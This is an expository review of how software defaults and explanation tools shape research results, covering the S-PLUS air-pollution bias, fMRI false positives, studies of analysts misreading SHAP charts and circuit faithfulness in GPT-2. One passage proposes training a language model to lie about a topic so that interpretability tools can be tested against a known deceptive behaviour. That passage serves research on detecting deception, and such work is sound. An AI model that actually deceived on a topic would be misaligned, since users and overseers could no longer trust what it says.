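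Ting (2026), in *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)*, attributes the ritual's success to the growth of American universities after the Second World War. The GI Bill sent more than two million veterans to college, and federal funding for university research rose from $138 million in 1953 to over $1.6 billion in 1970. There were too few trained statisticians to teach everyone, so departments relied on self-taught instructors. The statistician Harold Hotelling complained in 1948 that their textbooks copied one another and accumulated errors. A fixed procedure suited these conditions because a non-expert could teach and mark it, and an editor or grant officer could apply it without knowing the field. Ting barely mentions software, except to say that later students learned to feed their data into it.

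This explanation fits the timing better than one that starts with software, but it is an interpretation of historical documents. Ting doesn't compare fast-growing departments with slow-growing ones, which would better test whether growth was responsible. A review Ting cites also suggests that textbooks were mixing up terms from the two theories before the war, when the expansion had not yet begun.

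Publishers also had reasons to prefer a single procedure. Gigerenzer asked a well-known textbook's author why its later editions had dropped a chapter on Bayesian statistics, a rival approach. The author replied that the publisher had demanded a cookbook with one recipe.

The best evidence about editors' influence comes from the journal *Memory & Cognition*. Geoffrey Loftus, who edited it from 1994 to 1997, asked authors to show averages with error bars instead of routinely calculating p-values. The share of articles relying on the null ritual alone fell from 53% under the previous editor to 32% under Loftus, then rose to 55% in 2000 under the next editor, who gave no instructions about statistics. Statistical packages are unlikely to explain this fall and rise, since nothing suggests that authors changed software each time the editor changed.

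The software limited what Loftus could achieve. Many authors did not know how to get a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for an effect, from the output of their packages. Loftus estimated that he had requested about 300 of these intervals and calculated about 100 himself. Only 6% of articles during his editorship followed his advice fully and left out the ritual.

### SPSS in British sociology

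*SPSS as an ‘inscription device’*, by Uprichard, Burrows and Byrne, traces the use of SPSS in British sociology from 1968 to 2008. Before such packages, researchers had to write their own programs in Fortran. Even with SPSS, students at the University of Surrey in the mid-1970s punched their instructions onto cards, sent them to London and waited until the next day for either results or an error message. Versions for personal computers arrived in the mid-1980s, and teaching moved into computer labs. According to the paper, students there learned which buttons to click and which parts of the output to read. Textbooks gave less coverage to how researchers construct and interpret their data.

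Uprichard and colleagues give the stem-and-leaf plot as one example. It shows both the shape of the data and every value, whereas a histogram shows only the shape. For the ages 21, 24, 24 and 37, it has a row for the twenties with the digits 1, 4 and 4, and a row for the thirties with the digit 7. SPSS offered the histogram in its graph menu but put the stem-and-leaf plot behind a tick box under "descriptive statistics". They argue that this made the stem-and-leaf plot seem less useful. They didn't count how often researchers drew either plot, so the example shows that the histogram was easier to find, but not that researchers used it more.

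Their history also contains evidence against a strong effect. By 2008 the company behind SPSS was promoting data mining and "predictive analytics", yet most British sociologists kept using the same routine procedures. One reason was the cost of the extra licence the new products needed. Users also influenced the software, since the company supplied what its increasingly commercial users demanded.

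Factor analysis is a better example of a default that matched a bad habit. The method looks for a few underlying causes behind many correlated measurements, such as one "anxiety" factor behind ten survey answers. In *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, Preacher and MacCallum (2003) criticise a combination of three choices nicknamed "Little Jiffy". The first is to use principal components analysis, which doesn't separate measurement error from what the measurements share. The second is to keep every component that explains more of the variation than a single measurement does. The third is to apply "varimax" rotation, which makes the components easier to read but keeps them uncorrelated. A handout from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln lists these three choices as the defaults of SPSS's factor command.

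Preacher and MacCallum revisit an example from 1967, in which a fictional analyst applies the bundle of defaults known as Little Jiffy to measurements of 63 metal boxes. The 11 measurements, including volume, weight and surface area, all depend on five properties: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. Little Jiffy returned three components, which accounted for 90.7% of the variation. It put density and cost per pound in the same component, although they were meant to be independent. An analyst who didn't already know the five properties would have had a wrong answer, with a high percentage that made it look right. The defaults were not the only source of error, because the method also assumes straight-line relationships, and volume is a product of three lengths.

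Warnings about Little Jiffy go back to at least 1979, yet Preacher and MacCallum list 16 articles from 1994 to 2000 that used all or part of it. They think each use of a poor method reinforces the next. The example with the boxes predates SPSS by a year, so the package's developers cannot have invented Little Jiffy. Making it the default may have helped keep it in use, but nobody has compared SPSS users with users of a package that had other defaults.

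### When a tool becomes a theory

Gigerenzer's *From Tools to Theories* makes the bolder argument that scientists draw concepts for their theories from the tools they use every day, and that colleagues accept those theories more readily because they know the tools too.

One of his examples is the detection of faint sounds and lights. For about a century, psychologists had assumed that people notice a stimulus when its effect on the nervous system passes a fixed threshold. In 1954 Tanner and Swets proposed that the mind works like a statistician of the Neyman–Pearson school. It weighs two hypotheses, "noise" and "signal plus noise", and sets a cut-off according to how serious each possible mistake would be. Researchers then began to record both mistakes, as false alarms and misses, which had been uncommon. Tanner and Swets admitted that their theory appeared inconsistent with much of the existing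 data, so those data are unlikely to have inspired it.

Another example is Harold Kelley's 1967 theory that people work out causes by doing something like an analysis of variance in their heads. It received more than 900 citations within about a decade. Experimenters started to tell participants how often events occurred, because an analysis of variance needs repeated observations. The new research concentrated on one kind of causality, although Jean Piaget had distinguished 17 in children's thinking. Gigerenzer adds that astronomers in the early 19th century used similar tests to reject suspect observations, not theories, so if Kelley had lived then, he might have proposed that people use their expectations to decide which data to doubt.

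The evidence is strong in the case of detection theory, since Tanner himself called the model a "Neyman-Pearson" detector. Gigerenzer doesn't extend the argument to all theories, and a theory can come from a tool and still be right. The tools in these two cases were statistical techniques, not software packages, although in *How to Explain Behavior?* Gigerenzer later counted computers among the tools that psychologists turned into theories.

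Researchers who use sparse autoencoders every day might similarly come to think of a language model's processing as a short list of separate concepts. They could not tell from the output whether this was wrong, because an autoencoder returns such a list whatever the model is doing.

### Air pollution deaths and the S-PLUS defaults

In 2002 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a default in S-PLUS, a commercial statistics package, had inflated their own estimates of deaths from air pollution. They had compared daily deaths in the 90 largest US cities with levels of PM10, meaning particles less than 10 micrometres across. Deaths also vary with season and weather, so they used a generalized additive model, which fits smooth curves for those influences alongside the effect of pollution. Dominici, McDermott and colleagues (2002), in *On the Use of Generalized Additive Models in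 Time-Series Studies*, give a simplified version for Pittsburgh:

log(expected deaths) = α + β × PM10 + s₁(temperature) + s₂(time) + day of the week.

Here β is the effect of pollution, and s₁ and s₂ are the smooth curves. S-PLUS estimated β, fitted each curve to whatever the other parts of the model left unexplained, then repeated these steps. By default, version 3.4 stopped once a pass made a difference of less than 0.001, or after 10 passes.

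A simpler model helps to explain why stopping early matters. Suppose each unit of pollution adds 1 death, each unit of "winter" adds 10, and the two have a correlation of 0.6 (with both on a scale where the standard deviation is 1). On the first pass the estimate for winter is still zero, so the estimate for pollution comes out as 1 + 0.6 × 10 = 7. Later passes move the excess from pollution to winter. After pass k, the estimate for pollution is

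1 + 10 × 0.6^(2k−1),

which is 3.16 after the second pass, 1.78 after the third and 1.10 after the fifth. A program that stops after the third pass overstates the effect by 78%. If each unit of pollution added 5 deaths, the same excess of 0.78 would be an error of only 16%. The problem is therefore worst for small effects, and a stronger correlation makes the excess shrink more slowly. Dominici and colleagues found both patterns in their simulations.

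To measure the bias, they used Pittsburgh's real pollution and weather data to generate 1,000 artificial series of daily deaths with a known effect of pollution. The default settings overestimated the effect by 36% with one type of smooth curve and 42% with another. With a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ and up to 1,000 passes, the errors fell to 7% and 18%, so early stopping caused most of the bias.

They then reanalysed the real data from all 90 cities, both with the stricter settings and with a different model that S-PLUS could fit without this problem.

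| Analysis | Increase in deaths per 10 µg/m³ of PM10 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, default settings | 0.41% | 0.05 |
| Original model, strict settings | 0.27% | 0.05 |
| Different model | 0.21% | 0.06 |
| Different model, less flexible curve for time | 0.31% | 0.05 |

The default settings implied 41 extra deaths per 10,000 deaths, and the strict settings implied 27. Changing the time curve used to control for season moved the estimate by 10 deaths per 10,000, compared with 14 from correcting the default.

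The corrected analyses still supported the claim that particles raise the death rate. Samet, Dominici and colleagues (2002), in *New Problems for an Old Design*, put the probability of a harmful effect at essentially 100% with both the original and the stricter settings. But the stricter settings changed the estimated number of deaths, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was using in a formal risk assessment.

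S-PLUS had a separate fault that no setting could fix. It treated the smooth curves as straight lines when it calculated the uncertainty of the pollution effect, which made estimates for single cities look too precise. Dominici, McDermott and Hastie (2004) supplied new code for this calculation in *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*. They also report that the EPA was finishing a review of the evidence behind its limits on particles. Officials identified nearly 40 published articles and asked the researchers behind them to reanalyse their data, which delayed the review. The case connects a default to an output, to published claims and to a regulator's work, but it doesn't show that the EPA would otherwise have set a different limit.

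The case is also rare evidence of how researchers treat defaults. Dominici and colleagues write that relying on the default settings was standard practice in environmental epidemiology until they investigated. Several of them were biostatisticians, and they had relied on the defaults too, so expertise was not enough protection. S-PLUS's developers soon tightened the default to a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and 30 passes, which is still far looser than the settings in the reanalysis.

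### False positives in brain imaging

Functional MRI measures activity in many thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. Analysts often keep the voxels that pass a first cut-off, then test whether any cluster of neighbouring voxels is larger than chance would produce. *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested this method on scans of 499 healthy people at rest, analysing them as if the people had been doing a task. Any apparent activation in the roughly 3 million group analyses was therefore a false positive, and only 5% of the analyses should have produced one. With the common packages SPM, FSL and AFNI, the rate was as high as 70%.

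The main cause of the excess false positives was the packages' assumption that the similarity of noise between voxels falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans the curve has a longer tail, so chance produces larger clusters than the packages allowed for. SPM's default for the first cut-off was a p-value of 0.001 and FSL's was 0.01, and the looser cut-off led to many more false positives. A permutation test, which reshuffles the data to estimate how large chance clusters get, mostly kept the false positive rate close to 5%.

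Eklund and colleagues originally wrote that their results called some 40,000 studies into question. A correction changed this to "a number of" studies, and Nichols estimated that about 3,500 had used the most error-prone kind of cluster test. In *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, Cox and colleagues (2017), who maintain AFNI, accepted that the assumption about noise was generally wrong but objected that 70% was the worst result among thousands of cases. They also argued that Eklund and colleagues had overstated the effect of a bug in AFNI. Flandin and Friston, two of SPM's developers, read the results as support for SPM's method when analysts use the strict cut-off.

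If they are right, users who never thought about the cut-off were less likely to get false positives with SPM's default than with FSL's. We can't tell from the false-positive rates which published findings were false, because real experiments can contain real effects.

### The same data in four packages

Defaults can also affect tests taught in introductory courses. In *Researcher degrees of freedom in statistical software contribute to unreliable results*, Hodges, Stone and colleagues (2022) ran five nonparametric tests, which make few assumptions about the shape of the data, in SPSS, SAS, Stata and R. They used real and simulated samples of three sizes and compared every result with a hand calculation. The packages disagreed most notably on Pearson's chi-square test for two-by-two tables, where their p-values differed by 0.005 to 0.162, depending largely on the sample size.

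Hodges and colleagues describe three ways the calculations can vary. A package may calculate an exact probability or use an approximation that works best in large samples. If it approximates, it may or may not apply a "continuity correction" to account for replacing whole-number counts with a smooth curve. It may also adjust for tied values in tests based on ranks.

Suppose 13 of 20 patients recover with a drug and 6 of 20 recover without it. The usual chi-square formula gives 4.91, with a p-value of 0.027. The most common continuity correction lowers the statistic to 3.61 and raises the p-value to 0.057. Someone following the null ritual would report an effect without the correction and no effect with it. With ten times as many patients and the same recovery rates, both p-values are far below 0.001, so the correction would not change the reported result.

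Neither p-value is simply a mistake. Statisticians have argued about this correction since the 1940s, and Hodges and colleagues cite simulations in which it was too cautious for small and medium samples. A default can therefore change a conclusion even when the software works as its developers intended. Some packages also switch methods automatically, depending on the sample size or whether there are ties, and the output may not make this clear.

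Hodges and colleagues compared software packages rather than published papers, so they can't say how many findings depended on the choice of software. Psychologists are still studying how much defaults matter. SIPS's *How Much Do Unknown and Undisclosed Program Defaults Harm Reproducibility?* (2026), a proposal for a June 2026 conference session, invited people to run the same models on open datasets in R, Stata, SPSS, Mplus and SAS, using only the defaults, and record where the results differ.

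### Where interpretability has a right answer

Researchers could identify these errors because they had something to compare the output with. Dominici and colleagues knew the effect they had put into the artificial data, Eklund and colleagues knew that the resting scans contained no task, and Hodges and colleagues had the formulas.

Some interpretability results allow similar checks. If a model has few inputs, an analyst can calculate its SHAP values exactly and compare an approximation with them. Ten inputs form a manageable 1,024 subsets, but 30 form more than a billion. An analyst can also test SHAP's default sample of 100 comparison rows by using all the rows and checking whether any SHAP values change sign. The column of random numbers in scikit-learn's example serves the same purpose as the resting scans. nnterp's automatic tests could catch the bug that followed the Transformers 4.54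 update because it, too, was an error by any standard.

Known answers are harder to get for circuits. Researchers can write a simple program and translate it into the weights of a small transformer, so that they know what each component does. They can then count how many of the right components a tool finds under each setting. But these models are much smaller and tidier than a commercial language model. The pollution simulations were more realistic because they used a real city's weather and pollution, and the resting scans contained real scanner noise. For a more realistic test of circuits, researchers could train a large language model to lie about one topic. They would then know the behaviour but not the circuit, because the mechanism would come from training rather than from their own design.

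Null data pose a similar difficulty. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so researchers should distrust a tool that finds meaningful concepts in it. But this test can't show how often the tool reports a "deception" feature in a trained model that has none, because that would require a trained model known to be free of deception.

Many interpretability defaults have no correct value. In S-PLUS, a smaller tolerance always brought the estimate closer to the model's solution, and the only drawback was that it took more computing time. The 80% cut-off in the circuit-tracer package is different, because a graph with every node would be complete but unreadable. Setting it is more like choosing how flexible to make the curve for time in the pollution study, which no formula could settle. Samet and colleagues warned against treating any one model as correct and urged researchers to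 explore how their findings vary with the model, much as a multiverse analysis does. Whichever curve they chose, though, the pollution researchers were still estimating how many more people die when particle levels rise. A circuit researcher who replaces an attention head's output with an average instead of zero is measuring a different quantity, so the two results can differ and both be right.

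## Studies of data scientists using explanation tools

The pollution researchers relied on the defaults in S-PLUS, but we can't tell from their papers whether they trusted those settings or never looked at them. To find out how users interpret a tool's output, researchers have to watch them work or ask them. Several teams have done this with data scientists, most often those using SHAP. Their studies contain good evidence that people misread explanation charts and trust them too much, but much less evidence about defaults. Misreading a chart is a separate problem from overlooking its defaults, since someone who reads the chart correctly may still not know that another setting would have produced a different one.

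### Six problems in a census dataset

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use an explanation tool. The researchers had identified six problems that data scientists often face through earlier interviews. They built all six into a task in which a model uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant received a notebook with the data, a trained model and charts from either SHAP or InterpretML. The InterpretML charts explained a generalized additive model, the type used in the pollution study.

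| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
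| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases for debugging | Asked for improvements based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

On average, participants noticed about 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Each problem had its own question, and the marking was generous, giving credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer. Most successes came from the outdated data, which can be spotted without a chart, and from the 20 misclassified people. Participants found an average of only one of the four problems hidden in the data.

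Because the researchers had changed the ages of high earners only, the model learned that being exactly 38 predicts a high income, and its predictions spiked at that age. One InterpretML user saw this and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart described the model correctly, but the participant mistakenly accepted the spike as a fact about income instead of asking what had gone wrong with the data. A different default would probably not have prevented this mistake.

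All 11 participants had a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts helped them or got in their way.

### Trust in a popular tool

Several participants trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used. One said that a public tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were, but called SHAP "a pretty popular tool" and assumed that the charts used these values "for a reason". This participant suggested that log-odds might make relationships easier to judge.

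Consumers sometimes read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it, and this data scientist seems to have done the same. But whether SHAP reports log-odds depends on the library that built the model, so the participant may have inferred a judgement about readers that the developers never made. One remark can't show how common this reasoning is, only that people with technical training can fall into it.

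Other participants were less trusting. One SHAP user grew suspicious of how the package calculated its values and wanted to go back and check every answer. The same person noticed that the charts had different axis ranges, which many others missed, causing them to misjudge how much each input had contributed to a prediction. This display default may well have caused the misreading, but the researchers did not test charts with matching axes.

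### Scrambled explanations

Kaur and colleagues then used the same data, models and tools in a survey experiment with 197 people who had machine learning experience. They randomly assigned each person to SHAP or InterpretML, and to normal or scrambled charts. In the scrambled charts, they rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared most important, and vice versa. For example, if age had the longest bar and native country the shortest, participants would see "native country" beside the longest bar.

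Scrambling the charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, so they took in some of what the charts showed. But it didn't significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds rated it favourably. One person with scrambled SHAP charts concluded that it "makes actual sense" that a college education, a civilian spouse and white race are signs of a high income.

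The survey could have missed a modest effect on readiness. With about 100 people seeing each version, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations and a lower chance for smaller differences. The decision was also hypothetical. Still, the participants' comments fit the result, since most of those who gave high ratings relied on intuition from past projects rather than examining the explanations carefully.

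If that is how people decide, defaults may affect decisions less than beliefs. Scrambling the names distorts a chart far more than most changes to the settings would. A default that moves one input from third place to eighth may therefore change what an analyst thinks of a model without changing whether the analyst recommends it. This would do little to reassure a hospital or a bank, because correct explanations would also have little influence on the decision.

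Kaur and colleagues also tested whether people understood the charts by asking them to describe the axes of each one. For the chart that ranks inputs across the whole model, only 1.9% accurately described what the score measured. Another 48% just repeated the axis title, and 48% did not understand the score at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true answers. People who don't know that a bar represents an average are unlikely to wonder whether a different average would change the ranking.

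More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to use the model. But these results were exploratory, and some of the relationships were weak. For example, the correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations was −0.17.

InterpretML users answered more questions about the charts correctly than SHAP users did, and reported less mental effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were scrambled. But the two groups were looking at different models, so the study can't separate the effect of the charts from the effect of the model. Calculating SHAP values for the generalized additive model would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers applied SHAP to a model built from decision trees. The models were almost equally accurate, at 90.7% and 90.4%, but they could still have used the inputs differently. Five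 of the six researchers worked at Microsoft, which develops InterpretML.

### Ready-made charts

The experiment in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, by Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), included a group without an explanation tool. The researchers based their hypothesis on the theory of bounded rationality, which holds that people rarely weigh every option and instead settle for one that seems good enough. They expected ready-made charts to encourage this, and they registered their predictions before collecting data.

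They divided 119 practitioners into five groups. The control group had a model and ordinary code. Two groups had static charts from InterpretML or SHAP, and two had an interactive tool, either Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard or Google's What-If Tool. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about a model trained on the census data, again with the altered ages.

| Group | Average minutes on the questions | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) | Hints used (out of 5) |
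|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| InterpretML charts | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| What-If Tool | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 | 3.5 |

In one question, participants had to infer the model's income prediction for one person from a chart showing how much each input had raised or lowered it. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. Someone who looked only at the large negative influence of the model's starting value would probably choose a low income instead.

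The control group got about three of the five questions right, and the other groups about two. Every question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random clicking would score 40% on average. All four tool groups scored close to that. Kaur and colleagues conclude that people with ready-made charts settled for plausible answers, but random clicking would also produce "plausible" answers 60% of the time, because three of the five options counted as plausible. SHAP users chose them 55% of the time and What-If Tool users 65%. Only the InterpretML group clearly did better than chance at avoiding the implausible wrong answer.

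The scores don't show whether participants settled for a good-enough answer or barely tried. Kaur and colleagues recruited through social media and messaging platforms, among other channels, and paid participants $25 for completing the study, regardless of score. Inattention alone would not explain why the control group did better, but its harder task might have led careless participants to quit. The researchers added hints to discourage quitting, and each group ended up with between 22 and 25 people, so large differences in dropout seem unlikely.

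The control group could also get explanations, because its hints included code for ranking the inputs and a link to software for explaining individual predictions. These participants read documentation and wrote their own code far more often than the others. In effect, the experiment tested one important default, whether a tool shows charts automatically or leaves users to seek out explanations. It did not test which settings the charts should use, since each tool group saw only one version.

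In the 2024 study, people with more correct answers tended to be less confident in them, with a correlation of −0.25. But in the 2020 survey, people who read the charts more accurately were more confident that they understood them, with a correlation of 0.49. The results may be compatible because the questions differed. The 2020 survey included questions that people can answer by reading a chart, such as which input ranked third, while the 2024 questions required more reasoning about the data and the model. Finding a chart easy to read may make people more confident in conclusions that the chart doesn't support.

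### Novices and experts

In the 2024 experiment, prior experience slightly reduced errors from glancing quickly at a chart, but it did not stop people from settling for plausible answers. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the effects of experience in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They watched 11 novices and 12 experts explore data on Titanic passengers. Participants had SHAP charts and a tutorial, and could write their own code. They thought aloud as they worked, then answered ten multiple-choice questions.

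The novices based their account of the data on the charts. They moved quickly from the data to SHAP, studied each chart closely and returned to the charts before answering. One novice saw that passengers with expensive tickets had survived more often and supposed that they had been in safer parts of the ship with more lifeboats. The experts usually started with a hypothesis about the data. They examined one chart of each type, skimmed the rest and often wrote code to check a result in another way.

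Even so, the novices scored 80.9% and the experts 74.2%, a gap of less than one question in ten. The gap's standard error is about 7 percentage points, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The questions tested how well people reasoned about the model's outputs and the explanations, which favours anyone who has just studied every SHAP chart. Naqvi and colleagues attribute the scores more to working style than to ability. The result is a reason to doubt that experts always get more out of SHAP, but it isn't good evidence that novices understand models better.

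One expert asked which settings SHAP's tree explainer had used, and was unwilling to base decisions on the charts because "the selection of features and ordering for plots depends on these choices". The novices took SHAP's output as the truth about the model, so they had little reason to ask about the settings. They also preferred the simple bar charts, while the experts preferred denser charts that let them draw their own conclusions. Any effect of the standard bar chart might therefore be largest among novices.

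Several experts blamed SHAP for problems that came from the data or the model. Only two correctly distinguished faults in SHAP from problems in the data or model, and saw that the charts could help find such problems.

The "experts" were also young, since nobody in the study was over 30. Naqvi and colleagues separated the groups mainly by a test of AI literacy, and chose the cutoff after looking at the distribution of scores. They had abandoned an earlier round of recruitment, from Reddit and LinkedIn, after interviews showed that most of those participants knew less than their test scores implied and were using generative AI during the sessions. The 2024 experiment also advertised on social media, but it used an online survey, which gave the researchers less chance to catch people who had overstated their knowledge.

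### Four rankings of the same inputs

Okeson and colleagues came closer to varying a default, though in interviews rather than an experiment. Seven of the ten practitioners from their first interviews returned for a second session. Each saw a notebook with SHAP's usual ranking of inputs, by the average size of their contributions, and more detailed charts of every input. They said what they thought the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist and what they would check next.

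A second notebook added three other rankings. One ranked inputs by the full range of their SHAP values, another by that range without the top and bottom 5%, and the third by how often an input was among the three most influential for an individual. The participants then answered the same questions again.

Most people focused on three to five inputs near the top of the ranking when using the first notebook. They began to doubt their answers when using the second. One said of the four charts, "I'm not sure which one to trust". Five of the seven looked for inputs whose position changed between rankings and tried to find out why.

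In the census model, for instance, capital gains ranked third by average size. One participant had listed them among the influential inputs, but the new charts showed that they were among the top three for only 20% of people. Working hours were among the top three for 34%, although their average was lower than that of capital gains (0.43 versus 0.73). The participant concluded that a few extreme cases had raised capital gains in the usual ranking. Another participant, examining a model trained on health data, found a group of patients with diastolic blood pressure below 20. Such readings are hardly realistic, so the values were probably missing or wrong.

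Participants could have worked out much of this from the first notebook, which already included charts with a dot for every person. Okeson and colleagues conclude that the information wasn't prominent enough there to correct participants' overconfidence. If so, the ranking drew participants' attention even though better evidence was on the same page.

This is suggestive evidence that a display default influences what people say about a model. But everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, because the researchers wanted to observe how people used the standard chart before showing them anything else. Participants might have had second thoughts because they had more time, or because hearing the same question twice made them doubt their first answer. Notes beside the new rankings also suggested uses for them, such as finding outliers. The researchers did not score the explanations against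 a known answer, so participants who expressed more doubt were not necessarily more accurate.

People don't always stay with the first display when others are easy to reach. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners as they used a tool that could display explanations in several ways. The researchers wanted to know which display people preferred, but participants often used all of them and asked to be able to switch between them.

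The tool's explanations showed how much a piece of evidence changes the odds of an answer. For example, a fever might double the odds that a patient has flu. Most participants used the tool successfully but struggled with how likely each answer was before any evidence. If the odds of flu start at 1 to 100, doubling them still leaves flu unlikely. Extra displays can't fix this misunderstanding unless at least one makes the starting odds clear.

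### Changing the task to suit the toolkit

Users can also change the question they are asking. The clearest example comes from fairness toolkits, which measure whether a model treats groups of people differently and offer ways to reduce the difference. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) had 11 practitioners build a model to help schools decide which students needed tutoring, then showed them two toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360.

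Seven of the participants had set the task up as regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a grade. The toolkits had better support for classification, in which a model chooses a category. When they realised this, five of the seven switched to classification.

Suppose the pass mark is 10 out of 20. A regression model can distinguish a student with a predicted grade of 9 from one with a predicted grade of 3, but a model that predicts only "pass" or "fail" puts both in the same category, so a school with one tutoring place left couldn't use it to choose between them. Any later finding that the model was fair would also apply to predicting pass or fail, not to the task the participant had first thought appropriate.

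One participant switched to the type of model used in Fairlearn's example notebook because that made the notebook easier to follow. Another would have chosen classification from the start if they had known what the toolkits supported. Only two people in the study objected to letting a toolkit determine how the problem was framed.

This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a toolkit can steer its users. The participants had framed the problem before they saw the toolkits, and some said they changed their framing because of the toolkit. However, the study had no comparison group, and participants had only an hour-long interview to learn unfamiliar software. They said they would take similar shortcuts at work because time is always short. In a separate survey, 14 of 24 practitioners agreed that they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

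Most of the 11 also copied code from tutorials or documentation. Only one tried to think through what the choice of fairness measure or sensitive input might imply. Users who copy an example also copy its settings, so a tutorial can have the same effect as a default even when the software requires users to choose. The three-line example in SHAP's documentation could have the same effect, although Deng and colleagues did not study explanation tools.

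Some mistakes came from ideas participants already held, not from the toolkits. Seven participants tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring inputs such as sex, and none of them considered that other inputs might substitute for the missing information.

### What managers and customers see

A chart from an explanation tool can affect a decision even if the decision-maker has never used the tool. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, including banks, healthcare firms and social media companies. Model developers commonly shared rankings of inputs with colleagues in other roles. Many said that convincing others to trust a model often took priority in their interpretability work.

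One data scientist in finance described giving explanations and plots to the legal and compliance teams so that they could "carry that up the chain". As those teams came to trust the work, the data scientist's team gained more freedom to choose models and faced fewer demands for monitoring. Explanations could plausibly weaken oversight in this way. If a default setting had made the plots misleading, senior staff would have had little chance of noticing.

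Other accounts suggest that defaults can lose their influence when teams decide what to show users. A data scientist in healthcare explained that doctors had no use for a ranking of 200 inputs, and that even the top ten were not much help if doctors couldn't act on them. After several discussions, the team agreed on what to display, using their own judgement instead of the tool's selection.

A consultant said that the most important inputs were usually obvious, and that the interesting ones tended to appear around fifth or sixth place. A different ranking method could easily put other inputs in those places. In the census model that Okeson and colleagues studied, capital losses ranked eighth by average size but second by range. A consultant who stopped reading at sixth place would discuss capital losses with a client only if the inputs were ranked by range.

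Some practitioners compare methods before they share results. The data scientist in finance found that LIME's explanations changed a great deal from run to run, depending on the random seed and the inputs. They found SHAP more consistent but were careful not to call it good enough.

Charts can also reassure people without informing them. One participant in Deng and colleagues' study was uncomfortable about not being able to see what Fairlearn was doing to the data, but felt less uncomfortable after seeing its dashboard, a set of charts that its developers no longer maintain. Others thought managers would need attractive visualisations before adopting a toolkit, and a survey respondent wanted scorecards to share with customers and investors. In the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues, some people planned to persuade customers with the charts and the stories they had built around them, while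 others would have asked customers to trust their judgement.

Hong and colleagues recruited practitioners through their own contacts and relied on what those practitioners told them. The interviews show how explanations can reach managers, auditors and customers, but not how often a chart changes a decision. To learn that, researchers would need to follow charts through a company and ask the recipients what they concluded.

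### Testing a default directly

None of these studies randomly assigned people to versions of the same tool that differed in one default, and none observed researchers working on language models. The first gap would be fairly easy to fill, since Okeson and colleagues have published their notebooks and interview questions. Another team could show half of its participants the usual ranking and the other half the ranking by range, then ask everyone to write down what the model relies on.

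Capital losses would make a good test case because their position differs so much between the usual ranking and the ranking by range. If 10% of people who see the usual ranking mention capital losses, compared with 40% of those who see the ranking by range, an experiment with about 32 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Kaur and colleagues recruited three times as many people in total for their 2020 survey.

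It's harder to predict what a similar experiment with language-model researchers would find. Many write their own analysis code, and some build the tools, so they might check a surprising chart in another way, as the experts in Naqvi and colleagues' study did. But the data scientists in these studies could draw on everyday knowledge. Someone who knows something about careers and pay has reason to be suspicious when income appears to jump at exactly 38. Researchers know far less about what an attention head or a feature ought to do, so they may not notice when a default setting produces a strange result.

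## What happens to a circuit claim when the settings change

Researchers can test how a setting affects a tool's output by rerunning the tool, without recruiting participants. For circuits, they have most often done this with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The usual test is the "Mary and John" task, also called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once.

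In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task that recovered 87% of the whole model's preference for the right name. Other researchers have since rescored the circuit under different settings and found very different circuits for the same task. A reader who saw only the 87% figure could miss this and conclude that the circuit explains most of what the model does with such sentences.

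### Rescoring one circuit

The 87% is the circuit's faithfulness, its preference for "Mary" over "John" as a percentage of the whole model's. Wang and colleagues measured it by replacing the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over sentences that contain three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences have the same structure but no repeated name, so no single name is the right completion.

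*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) kept the circuit the same and changed how it was scored. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the score rose substantially. The score fell when they replaced activations with values from a single three-name sentence instead of average values, although the drop could have been due to chance when they ablated connections. It also fell when they ablated every word position instead of only the positions the circuit leaves out.

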